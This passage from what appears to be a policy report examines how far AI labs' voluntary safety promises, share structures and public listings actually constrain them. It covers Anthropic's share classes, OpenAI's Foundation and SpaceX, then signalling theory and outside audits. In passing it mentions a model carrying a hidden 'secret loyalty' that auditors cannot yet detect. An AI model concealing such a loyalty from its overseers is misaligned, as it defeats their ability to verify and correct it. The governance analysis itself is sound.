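Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its other figures support 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes an average of 16.7%. Meta scored zero, but it published the weights of its flagship model at the time, so it had less to protect than a lab with only closed models.

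These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero. Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio even if they made none. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although its Superalignment team ended during the period covered. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which relied on self-reported answers from six of the first seven signatories, also found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information.

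None of the eight commitments required a company to give up control of anything, so a lab could score 100% and still hold as much power as before.

### Promises to the state attorneys general

OpenAI made more enforceable promises in 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission. It also confirms that a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute.

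Not For Private Gain reviewed the public evidence of compliance in September 2026. It found that the safety committee had used its power, citing court testimony by the chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, which it had promised to do within a year.

The review also covered OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy for dangerous models. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year, but had not updated it for 17 months. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to write safeguards for the most dangerous category of model before any model reached it, but it put its Astra model in that category before writing them. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and announce new safeguards in August, so the policy had some effect.

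### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, resembles the 2023 pledges more than the agreement with California. Its commitments are voluntary and, as Görgen complained, no public authority can punish a breach.

On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, so this promise is easier to check than the vaguely worded ones of 2023. But the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Hiring an auditor also doesn't give anyone outside the company control over its models, although a good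 auditor might discover that a few executives could secretly alter one.

### Changed circumstances or higher costs?

Labs usually defend a revised promise by saying that circumstances changed. OpenAI designed its profit cap when a single lab seemed likely to dominate, and several now compete. Anthropic hoped that governments would follow its example, and the US government mostly did not. Keeping a promise after circumstances change can do harm, because a careful lab that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. Williams and Freund were unhappy about Anthropic's change at first, but concluded that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one on paper that the company would not follow.

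In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke the company's commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

The labs had foreseen some of the circumstances they later cited as reasons for withdrawing promises. OpenAI's Charter warned about a competitive race in 2018, and Anthropic's first policy had a clause about reckless rivals. A race is a poor reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because that is when the promise is most valuable.

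The timing also supports the critics. OpenAI dropped its cap when it needed hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, and its safety team went without chips when every team wanted them. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it reached the levels that would have required the most expensive safeguards. Each revision in the table gave the lab more freedom, with the partial exception of Anthropic's new duty to report on risks. If the labs had only been correcting bad forecasts, some revisions should have made their commitments stricter.

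The labs have kept some expensive promises. In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it was defending its limits on military use of Claude, and it kept those limits when the government threatened its business. Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so any record of this kind probably makes the labs look somewhat worse than they are.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) suggests that a company that builds superintelligence because others would build it less safely has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to change that situation. In March, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's campaigning for regulation fell short of what its own argument implied. The legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would let the government block his own company's training runs, comes closer. A promise to pause if rivals also pause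 would have been more honest from the start, though someone other than the lab would have to judge whether they had.

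## How does a stock market listing change who controls a lab?

Most of the labs' promises last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them, so it matters who can replace those people. At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. When a company lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), it sells shares to the public. If every share carried an equal vote, a listing would spread control as well as ownership.

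Many companies avoid this by giving some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everybody else's shares have one. The founder's part of the vote is

10*f* ÷ (1 + 9*f*)

This passes one half when *f* is just over 9%. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61% of Meta's votes through such shares, and Google's two founders control just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

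### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $94 billion for roughly 6% of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
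|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the directors |
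| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' single Class F share is enough to decide the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares does not dilute the Class F share. Anthropic tells buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

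The largest outside owners have even less say in elections. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as remedies if Anthropic fails to pay rent. SpaceX, a direct competitor, has a computing contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

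The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses the other four directors. In October its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot themselves block a model's release. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

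The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break ties under the charter then in force. Until the trust filled its fourth seat, its directors could not outvote the others, even by voting together.

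The trust can also lose all its power. In June, Fortune (2026) described a law paper that found a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the people best placed to overrule the trust now work for the company it oversees.

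The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the company that holds it for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to use its votes. If they cannot agree, the votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, which would leave the decision to the public. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. After the share lapses, the trust still elects most of the board, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

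### Giving away shares and keeping votes

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If all seven keep the pledge, they will give away about $112 billion at that price.

| | Before the gifts | After the gifts |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' part of the company | A little under 10% | About 2% |
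| General votes from the founders' share | 50.1% | 50.1% |

Their votes on the Class F share would be the same even if they gave away 98%, so the pledge could spread an enormous amount of money while transferring almost no control. Charities that received Class A shares would split the 49.9% with the public. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and those shares carry no votes.

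Giving away the money might make the founders better at protecting a mission, because they would gain less by putting profit first. But it would also shield them financially from their own mistakes, since with 2% of the company between them, they would bear only two cents of every dollar that a bad decision cost shareholders. This is the usual objection to letting people control a company they mostly do not own.

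### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI has not made its listing papers public, so nobody outside the company and its advisers can yet say what votes its public shares would carry. When it filed a confidential draft in June, it said that going public "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). In September it ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the new target is the first half of 2027.

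Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has had the right to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the business. This right is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so selling new shares would reduce its share of the profits but not its power over the board. As at Anthropic, voting power can be separate from financial ownership, but at OpenAI a charity keeps that power.

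The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. Most of them also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He seems to be the second director without a seat on the business's board that OpenAI had promised the state of Delaware.

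Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the safety committee can halt a release. That power rests on the agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI cannot drop it on its own, though it could ask for new terms. One scholar told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked, if its structure made it hard to list at a good price. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI recently cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because demand fell short of its expectations. Investors may have had reasons unrelated to the Foundation.

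In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show that profit prevailed over caution. But a board may clearly be unable to use its legal powers if employees would leave with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees, whose votes could help the founders overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, might also side with their leaders.

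### SpaceX

SpaceX has the simplest structure of the three. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. When the company filed its papers in May 2026, Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of all votes (investingLive, 2026). Ordinary savers could still buy Class A shares, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) offered Europeans up to 55.6 million of them at no more than $162 each.

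According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk elects most of the board as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he holds a majority of all votes. Only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), officials who oversee public investment funds objected that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

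Anthropic's founders could keep control with hardly any shares, whereas Musk's control of SpaceX depends on shares that he owns, though he may need far fewer than he has. Ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when their owner sells them. If SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares do, Musk could sell more than 90% of his and still outvote the few other Class B holders, which would be enough to choose most of the board.

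| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The trust | The Foundation, which chooses all of them | Musk |
| Who can remove directors | The trust for its four, while the founders control the vote for the other three | The Foundation | Musk |
| What would end the special votes | The departure of five founders, though the trust's rights have no end date | No end date, but a listing could bring new terms | Musk losing his majority of Class B votes |
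| Who could change the structure | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Foundation, with the attorneys general where their agreements apply | Musk, who has enough votes to pass almost any resolution |

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation with no such duty.

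The duty to balance permits directors to do more than it requires of them. Delaware's statute protects any decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board would pass this test if it held back a risky model for six months, even if the delay cost billions, and would probably also pass if it released the model early to keep up with a careless rival.

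Only shareholders can sue over this balance. Customers and people harmed by a model may have other legal claims, but not this one. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, shareholders need only $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so a modest pension fund could bring a case. The listing has therefore made it much easier to sue over Anthropic's public purpose, though it hasn't improved the chances of winning.

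The directors of OpenAI's business have a stricter duty on safety and security. As a condition of the 2025 restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required them to consider only the mission when they decide these questions, without weighing shareholders' profits against it. Public officials can enforce this condition, so it depends less on investors and more on who wins the next election for attorney general.

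A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation, as xAI did with little notice. Since 2020 Delaware has let a company drop the status with its board's approval and a simple majority of votes, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have enough votes but do not choose most of the board, so on paper they would need either the trust's directors to agree or the employees to help them overrule the trust.

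### What a company risks by misleading investors

A prospectus is the part of the filing that a company gives to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the filing misstated or left out a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would think important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, though they usually do when they sue over a speech or a blog post. If a false statement came to light and Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because of it, buyers in the offering could claim $23 a share, or about $26 billion if all of them sued.

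Forecasts in a first offering also get less protection than later ones. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for listed companies, which generally protects a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Suppose a lab wrote in its first prospectus that it expected to spend a tenth of its computing budget on safety, then spent a fiftieth. It could not use the safe harbour, but it could have if it had made the same forecast a year after listing. The lab would still have some defence, because judges protected forecasts that came with specific warnings even before Congress acted, and a forecast isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. A shareholder would have a better case with evidence that the lab never believed the figure or knew of facts that undermined it.

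Vague aspirations are much safer for a company than specific statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders that the chief executive's conduct had made the company's published code of ethics misleading. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations, which a reasonable investor would not take as a guarantee. A judge in such a case has to decide whether a statement was false when the company made it. That is much easier to check for a statement that a trust elected four of the company's seven directors than for a statement that the company "aspires" to share the benefits of AI.

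These rules give companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. A cautious lawyer would advise much the same wording, whatever the founders privately intend.

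Securities law also protects only investors' money. If a lab used its AI to gain political power and its shares doubled as a result, shareholders would have no loss to sue over, even if the prospectus had misled them about the lab's intentions.

### Owners around the world

A listing does force a company to reveal a lot, including audited accounts, its main risks and the names of its largest owners. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well companies such as OpenAI are governed, because they do not have to publish much. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that using AI to improve AI is central to its business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, according to Mowshowitz. People who want to slow that kind of research can now cite the company's own account of why it will be reluctant to stop.

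Nick Bostrom makes a broader case for selling shares in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that private companies develop AGI under government rules and that people worldwide be able to invest in them. He compares this with a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory like CERN. Open investment would share the gains more widely than a national project would, and countries whose citizens owned part of the leading lab would have less reason to sabotage it. It could also start soon, since stock exchanges and company law already exist.

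Bostrom's proposal is more persuasive about money than about power. People without savings cannot buy shares, and even in the United States the richest tenth of households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock. A public wealth fund could include everyone else. But even if every adult on Earth owned an equal part of Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares, the founders and the trust would still elect the whole board. Global investors would have a reason to want the lab to succeed but no way to influence what it does. Bostrom relies on government rules for much of that influence, so his model depends on the quality of those rules.

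### Pressure to grow

Investors usually buy shares because they expect the company to grow, and they remind a listed company's directors of this every quarter. A founder with most of the votes can ignore them. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run. That decision might have been harder for a board that needed disappointed shareholders to re-elect it.

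Voting control does not protect a lab from its financial obligations. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would earn about $67 billion a year, less than it owes in the first year, and the full commitments would equal more than 13 years of revenue. The offering and a concurrent private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic can comfortably pay for the first year. After that it needs either much higher revenue or more money from investors.

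The listing eases that pressure for now, because the company has cash that shareholders cannot demand back. But without the listing Anthropic would have had to raise money elsewhere, and most of the commitments came before it. The size of a lab's computing contracts is probably a better guide to how hard it will push for growth than whether its shares are publicly traded. OpenAI is still private and has comparable bills.

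### Guardians or rulers?

Supporters of founder control say it lets a lab refuse a profitable but dangerous project. In an ordinary listed company, an investor who disliked the refusal could campaign for new directors or welcome a takeover bid. At Anthropic, no such campaign can succeed without the founders or the trust. Ritter's figures suggest that founder control needn't hurt investors. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, successful founders can demand better terms, so the special votes may be more a result of a company's promise than a cause of its returns. The figures also don't show whether founders protected a mission.

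Google and Meta offer a little evidence that founder control does not reliably protect a listed company's commitments. Google's founders held most of Alphabet's votes when the company dropped its ban on building AI for weapons, and Mark Zuckerberg held most of Meta's when he retreated from open models. No outside shareholder could have forced either change. The founders or the managers they trusted changed their minds, and the founders' voting control protected what they wanted at the time.

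The same power looks worse to anyone who fears that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else. Seven founders at Anthropic and one person at SpaceX can decide most of the votes that would otherwise be up to ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's trust makes its structure less concentrated than SpaceX's, since the founders alone cannot replace a majority of the board. The Foundation also makes OpenAI's structure less concentrated than SpaceX's, as long as its directors are willing to act against Altman. But the trustees and nonprofit directors are also small groups that choose their own successors, and the public doesn't elect any of them.

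Large investors who dislike special votes often ask companies to end them on a fixed date, typically within seven years of listing. The founders' share at Anthropic instead ends when enough founders leave, which could take decades. A fixed date would stop a temporary safeguard from becoming permanent, but it could also fall just as a lab was deciding whether to release its most dangerous model, and give that decision to whoever had bought the most shares.

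## What makes a company's promise possible to test?

A lab that wants to share power over AI and a lab that only wants good publicity can publish the same principles. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. A company can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by adding terms that would hurt it if it broke its promise.

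### Promises an insincere company would avoid

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of costly signals. In its example, an employer cannot tell in advance which workers will produce 1 unit of value and which will produce 2. Education costs the less productive workers twice as much, in money and effort, as it costs the others. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else, so passing for a productive worker is worth an extra 1. If the required education costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the others 0.75, only the more productive workers will get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

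A promise separates sincere companies from insincere ones under the same condition:

sincere firm's cost < benefit of being believed < insincere firm's cost

Suppose a lab would gain $2 billion from being believed, through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. It could promise to let an outside body delay any new model by three months. That might cost a sincere lab $1 billion, because it would have spent most of the time testing anyway, and an insincere lab $5 billion, because it planned to rush, so only the sincere lab would sign. If the promise cost each of them $100 million, both would sign, and if it cost each of them $3 billion, neither would. The insincere lab would also sign the original promise if being believed were worth $6 billion because it was about to sell shares.

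*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways political leaders make signals costly. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. A lab sinks costs when it builds secure rooms for inspectors, and ties its hands when it signs a contract with a penalty for breaking its promise. Of the two, only the penalty gives the lab a reason to keep its word next year, because the money for the rooms is already spent.

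A refundable deposit combines the two. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek calls such costs "reducible" because whoever pays them can recover some of the money by following through. In his experiments, all the mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

### How much a signature should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer learns when a company signs a promise:

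odds of sincerity after signing = odds before × (share of sincere firms that would sign ÷ share of insincere firms that would sign)

Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a company is sincere. If 90% of sincere firms and 90% of insincere firms would sign a commitment, the observer learns nothing from the company's signature. If 90% of sincere firms but only 10% of insincere firms would sign, the signature raises the odds that the company is sincere to 9 to 1, or 90% confidence.

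| Sincere firms that would sign | Insincere firms that would sign | Confidence if the company signs | Confidence if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

In the bottom row, the promise is so demanding that most sincere firms also refuse it. Signing is therefore very strong evidence that a firm is sincere, but refusing is only weak evidence that it isn't.

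Nobody knows the real percentages, but observers can ask how much a company would lose by making a promise it didn't mean. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps in the September White House accord. An insincere lab would lose little by signing such a document, so the signatures belong near the top of the table.

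### Why reputation is not enough

Labs make promises every year, so they can build a reputation, unlike Spence's job-seekers, who enter the market too rarely. The fear of losing people's trust might keep labs honest, but such fear often isn't enough, and *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses the debts of English kings to explain why.

A king who repaid his loans could borrow again, which gave him a reason to repay. But a king who might lose his throne in a war cared much less about whether he could borrow ten years later, and rulers in that position often broke their agreements. Even in peacetime the early Stuart kings were unreliable debtors. In 1604–05 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for a year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

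A lab in a race is in a similar position. Suppose breaking a promise would gain it $10 billion now but cost it $2 billion a year in lost trust, starting next year. If the lab values each year's money at 95% of the previous year's, those losses are worth $38 billion today, and it keeps its word. If it fears that it won't survive the race and values each year's money at only 50% of the previous year's, the losses are worth $2 billion, and it breaks the promise. Reputation is therefore the weakest check on a lab during a race, when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic cited its rivals' pace when it dropped its promise to pause.

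After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth, who stood to lose if the Crown defaulted. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government. But interest rates did not fall immediately, so historians disagree about how much changed in 1688.

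Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more bodies a veto can make a government more credible, depending on the partisan interests in the society. For AI, that means an outside enforcer helps only if it has its own reasons to hold a lab to its word. A regulator whose officials hope to work for the labs might approve every change a lab wants to make to its commitments.

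### Six criteria for a testable promise

A lab that is tempted to break a promise has to weigh the gain against the likely punishment:

expected cost of breaking the promise = chance that someone proves the breach × penalty

If the penalty is $10 billion and the chance of proof is 10%, the expected cost is $1 billion, and a lab that would gain $2 billion will break the promise. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $5 billion and the lab will keep it. Six features raise one or other of these numbers, or stop the lab from escaping both:

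- **A defined quantity.** The lab and its critics need to agree on what would count as a breach.
- **A date.** A lab can always say that it will keep an undated promise later.
- **Evidence outsiders can see.** Without it, only the lab knows whether it has complied.
- **A named verifier.** Somebody must have the job of looking, and the access to do it.
- **A penalty.** Proof of a breach should cost the lab more than it gained.
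- **A high cost of reversal.** Otherwise the lab can cancel the promise just before it would have to pay.

The labs' latest pledge sets a clear deadline for hiring outside auditors, 31 December 2026. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A committee of each company's own board is to review compliance, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January.

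Altman's principle of democratisation is much vaguer. It requires "key decisions about AI" to go through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". A testable version might read:

> By 30 June 2027, OpenAI will give an assembly of 200 adults binding votes on three matters: what its models may say about elections, how much notice it must give before withdrawing a model from a country, and when it may refuse to serve a competitor. An independent body will choose the assembly's members by lot. OpenAI will publish each decision within a week and carry it out within 90 days. An auditor appointed by California's attorney general will check that it has done so. For each month of delay, OpenAI will pay 1% of its annual revenue into a fund it does not control. It may change these terms only with the assembly's consent and a year's notice.

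| Criterion | The December auditor pledge | The rewritten principle |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | One auditor, with no stated qualifications | Three decisions, 200 people |
| Date | For hiring, but not for finishing | 30 June 2027, then 90 days for each decision |
| Evidence outsiders can see | Whether a company names an auditor | Published decisions and the public model's behaviour |
| Named verifier | The company's own board committee | An auditor the state appoints |
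| Penalty | None, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding" | 1% of annual revenue a month |
| High cost of reversal | None, because the pledge is voluntary | The assembly's consent and a year's notice |

The rewritten version still leaves room for argument, for instance over which countries the 200 people come from. OpenAI could also have good reasons to refuse it, such as doubt that an assembly would decide wisely. But if OpenAI signed, it would hand over three specific powers, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

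### What each kind of verifier can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed recent plan for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to interview staff and see confidential material, including the inside of models, training processes, records of how a lab divides its compute, and governance documents. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's safety team received its promised 20% of compute, instead of leaving the question to anonymous sources.

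Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend that leading labs aim for the second in the near term. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor today therefore cannot be sure that a lab's leaders aren't hiding something important, such as a secret loyalty in a model. The proposal concentrates on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would need further instructions to check promises about sharing power, though they could use much of the same evidence.

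Legislators can give regulators powers that an invited auditor lacks, such as demanding documents a lab would rather withhold, questioning executives under oath and fining the company. Regulators can also compare a lab's records with those of its suppliers, so a lab that claimed to have 100,000 chips would have to explain an invoice for 150,000 chips. Their weakness is a lack of expertise. Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations and have a public-interest body set standards for the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

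Whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about, such as an unlisted model or an order to alter one. But each employee sees only part of a company, may misunderstand it, and risks losing a job or valuable shares by speaking. Legal protection reduces that risk, but it can't help if AI systems do the sensitive work and no employee knows about it. Automating a lab's research could therefore remove this check just as it became more important.

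Technical attestation uses cryptography to check facts about a computer without relying on its owner's word. A program condenses a model's weights into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. An inspector tests a model and records its fingerprint. Later, secure hardware in the data centre computes the fingerprint of the model it is running and signs the result. If the two fingerprints match, and the hardware is sound, the lab is running the model the inspector tested. This could show that a lab's staff and its customers use the same weights. It can't show that the model is safe or loyal, or that the lab isn't running a different model on machines outside the scheme.

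### Passing the audit and breaking the promise

Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A lab can exploit this without falsifying anything. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the lab commissions ten independent tests and publishes only the best result, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one pass to publish. Registering every test in advance and publishing all the results would prevent this.

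A lab can also limit an evaluation to a few controls, and Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on those controls for an endorsement of the whole system. She adds that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped to design the controls. Even an accurate report can soon become misleading, because models and the software around them change constantly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

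Auditors who depend on the companies they audit for income have a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms face the same problem, but a large one has thousands of clients and can do without any one of them. Only six companies made the December pledge, so a specialist auditor that offended one could lose a sixth of its potential customers in that group. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between labs and audit firms. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. One option would be to charge every lab a levy and let a public body assign the auditors.

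Honest measurement doesn't help if the target is poorly chosen. A lab could give safety research the slowest fifth of its chips, or publish a model's weights only after they had become obsolete. The Decoder observed of Altman's principles that OpenAI could reach its goal of wide access and still be a central provider. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and adjust an audit's scope as problems emerge. That makes targets harder to game, but a lab would be less able to know in advance what it must do to comply.

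### Changing a promise when the facts change

A rigid promise can be dangerous. A lab that had bound itself in 2024 to publish the weights of every model might now have to release one that can break into company networks. Fearon found a similar danger in foreign policy, where leaders who tie their hands run a greater risk of war.

A promise can be firm without being permanent if it includes a procedure for revising it. After 1688 the Crown could still change its agreements, but not alone. A lab could likewise state in advance who must approve a change, what evidence would justify one and which terms apply in the meantime. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies that made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That end condition was reasonably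 clear, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Labs need a faster way to suspend a promise in an emergency. If a lab discovered a dangerous ability in a model it had promised to publish, it could suspend the promise for 30 days. After that, it would have to publish the weights unless an outside body agreed that the danger was real. The outside body might be slow or mistaken, and it would need access to the model. Altman's promise to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change is weaker, because OpenAI would have to explain a change but wouldn't need anyone else's consent to make it.

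Who approves revisions to a promise affects what observers can learn from the original promise. If an independent body decides, a sincere lab can expect relief when circumstances really change, so it risks less by making the promise. An insincere lab that merely finds the promise inconvenient still has to keep it or accept the penalty. If the lab itself decides, both kinds of lab can make the promise at little risk, so observers learn little from it about whether the lab is sincere.

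## Which measurements would tell decentralisation from rhetoric, and what do they show now?

Few of the labs' statements about sharing power meet the six criteria for a testable promise, but outsiders can still measure what the labs do. A lab that was spreading power would release its best models soon after its own staff began using them, make it easy for customers to leave, and ask legislators for the same policies it supports in its essays.

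The ten indicators below and their thresholds are this report's own proposals. The thresholds are judgements, and someone who fears misuse more than domination would set several of them differently.

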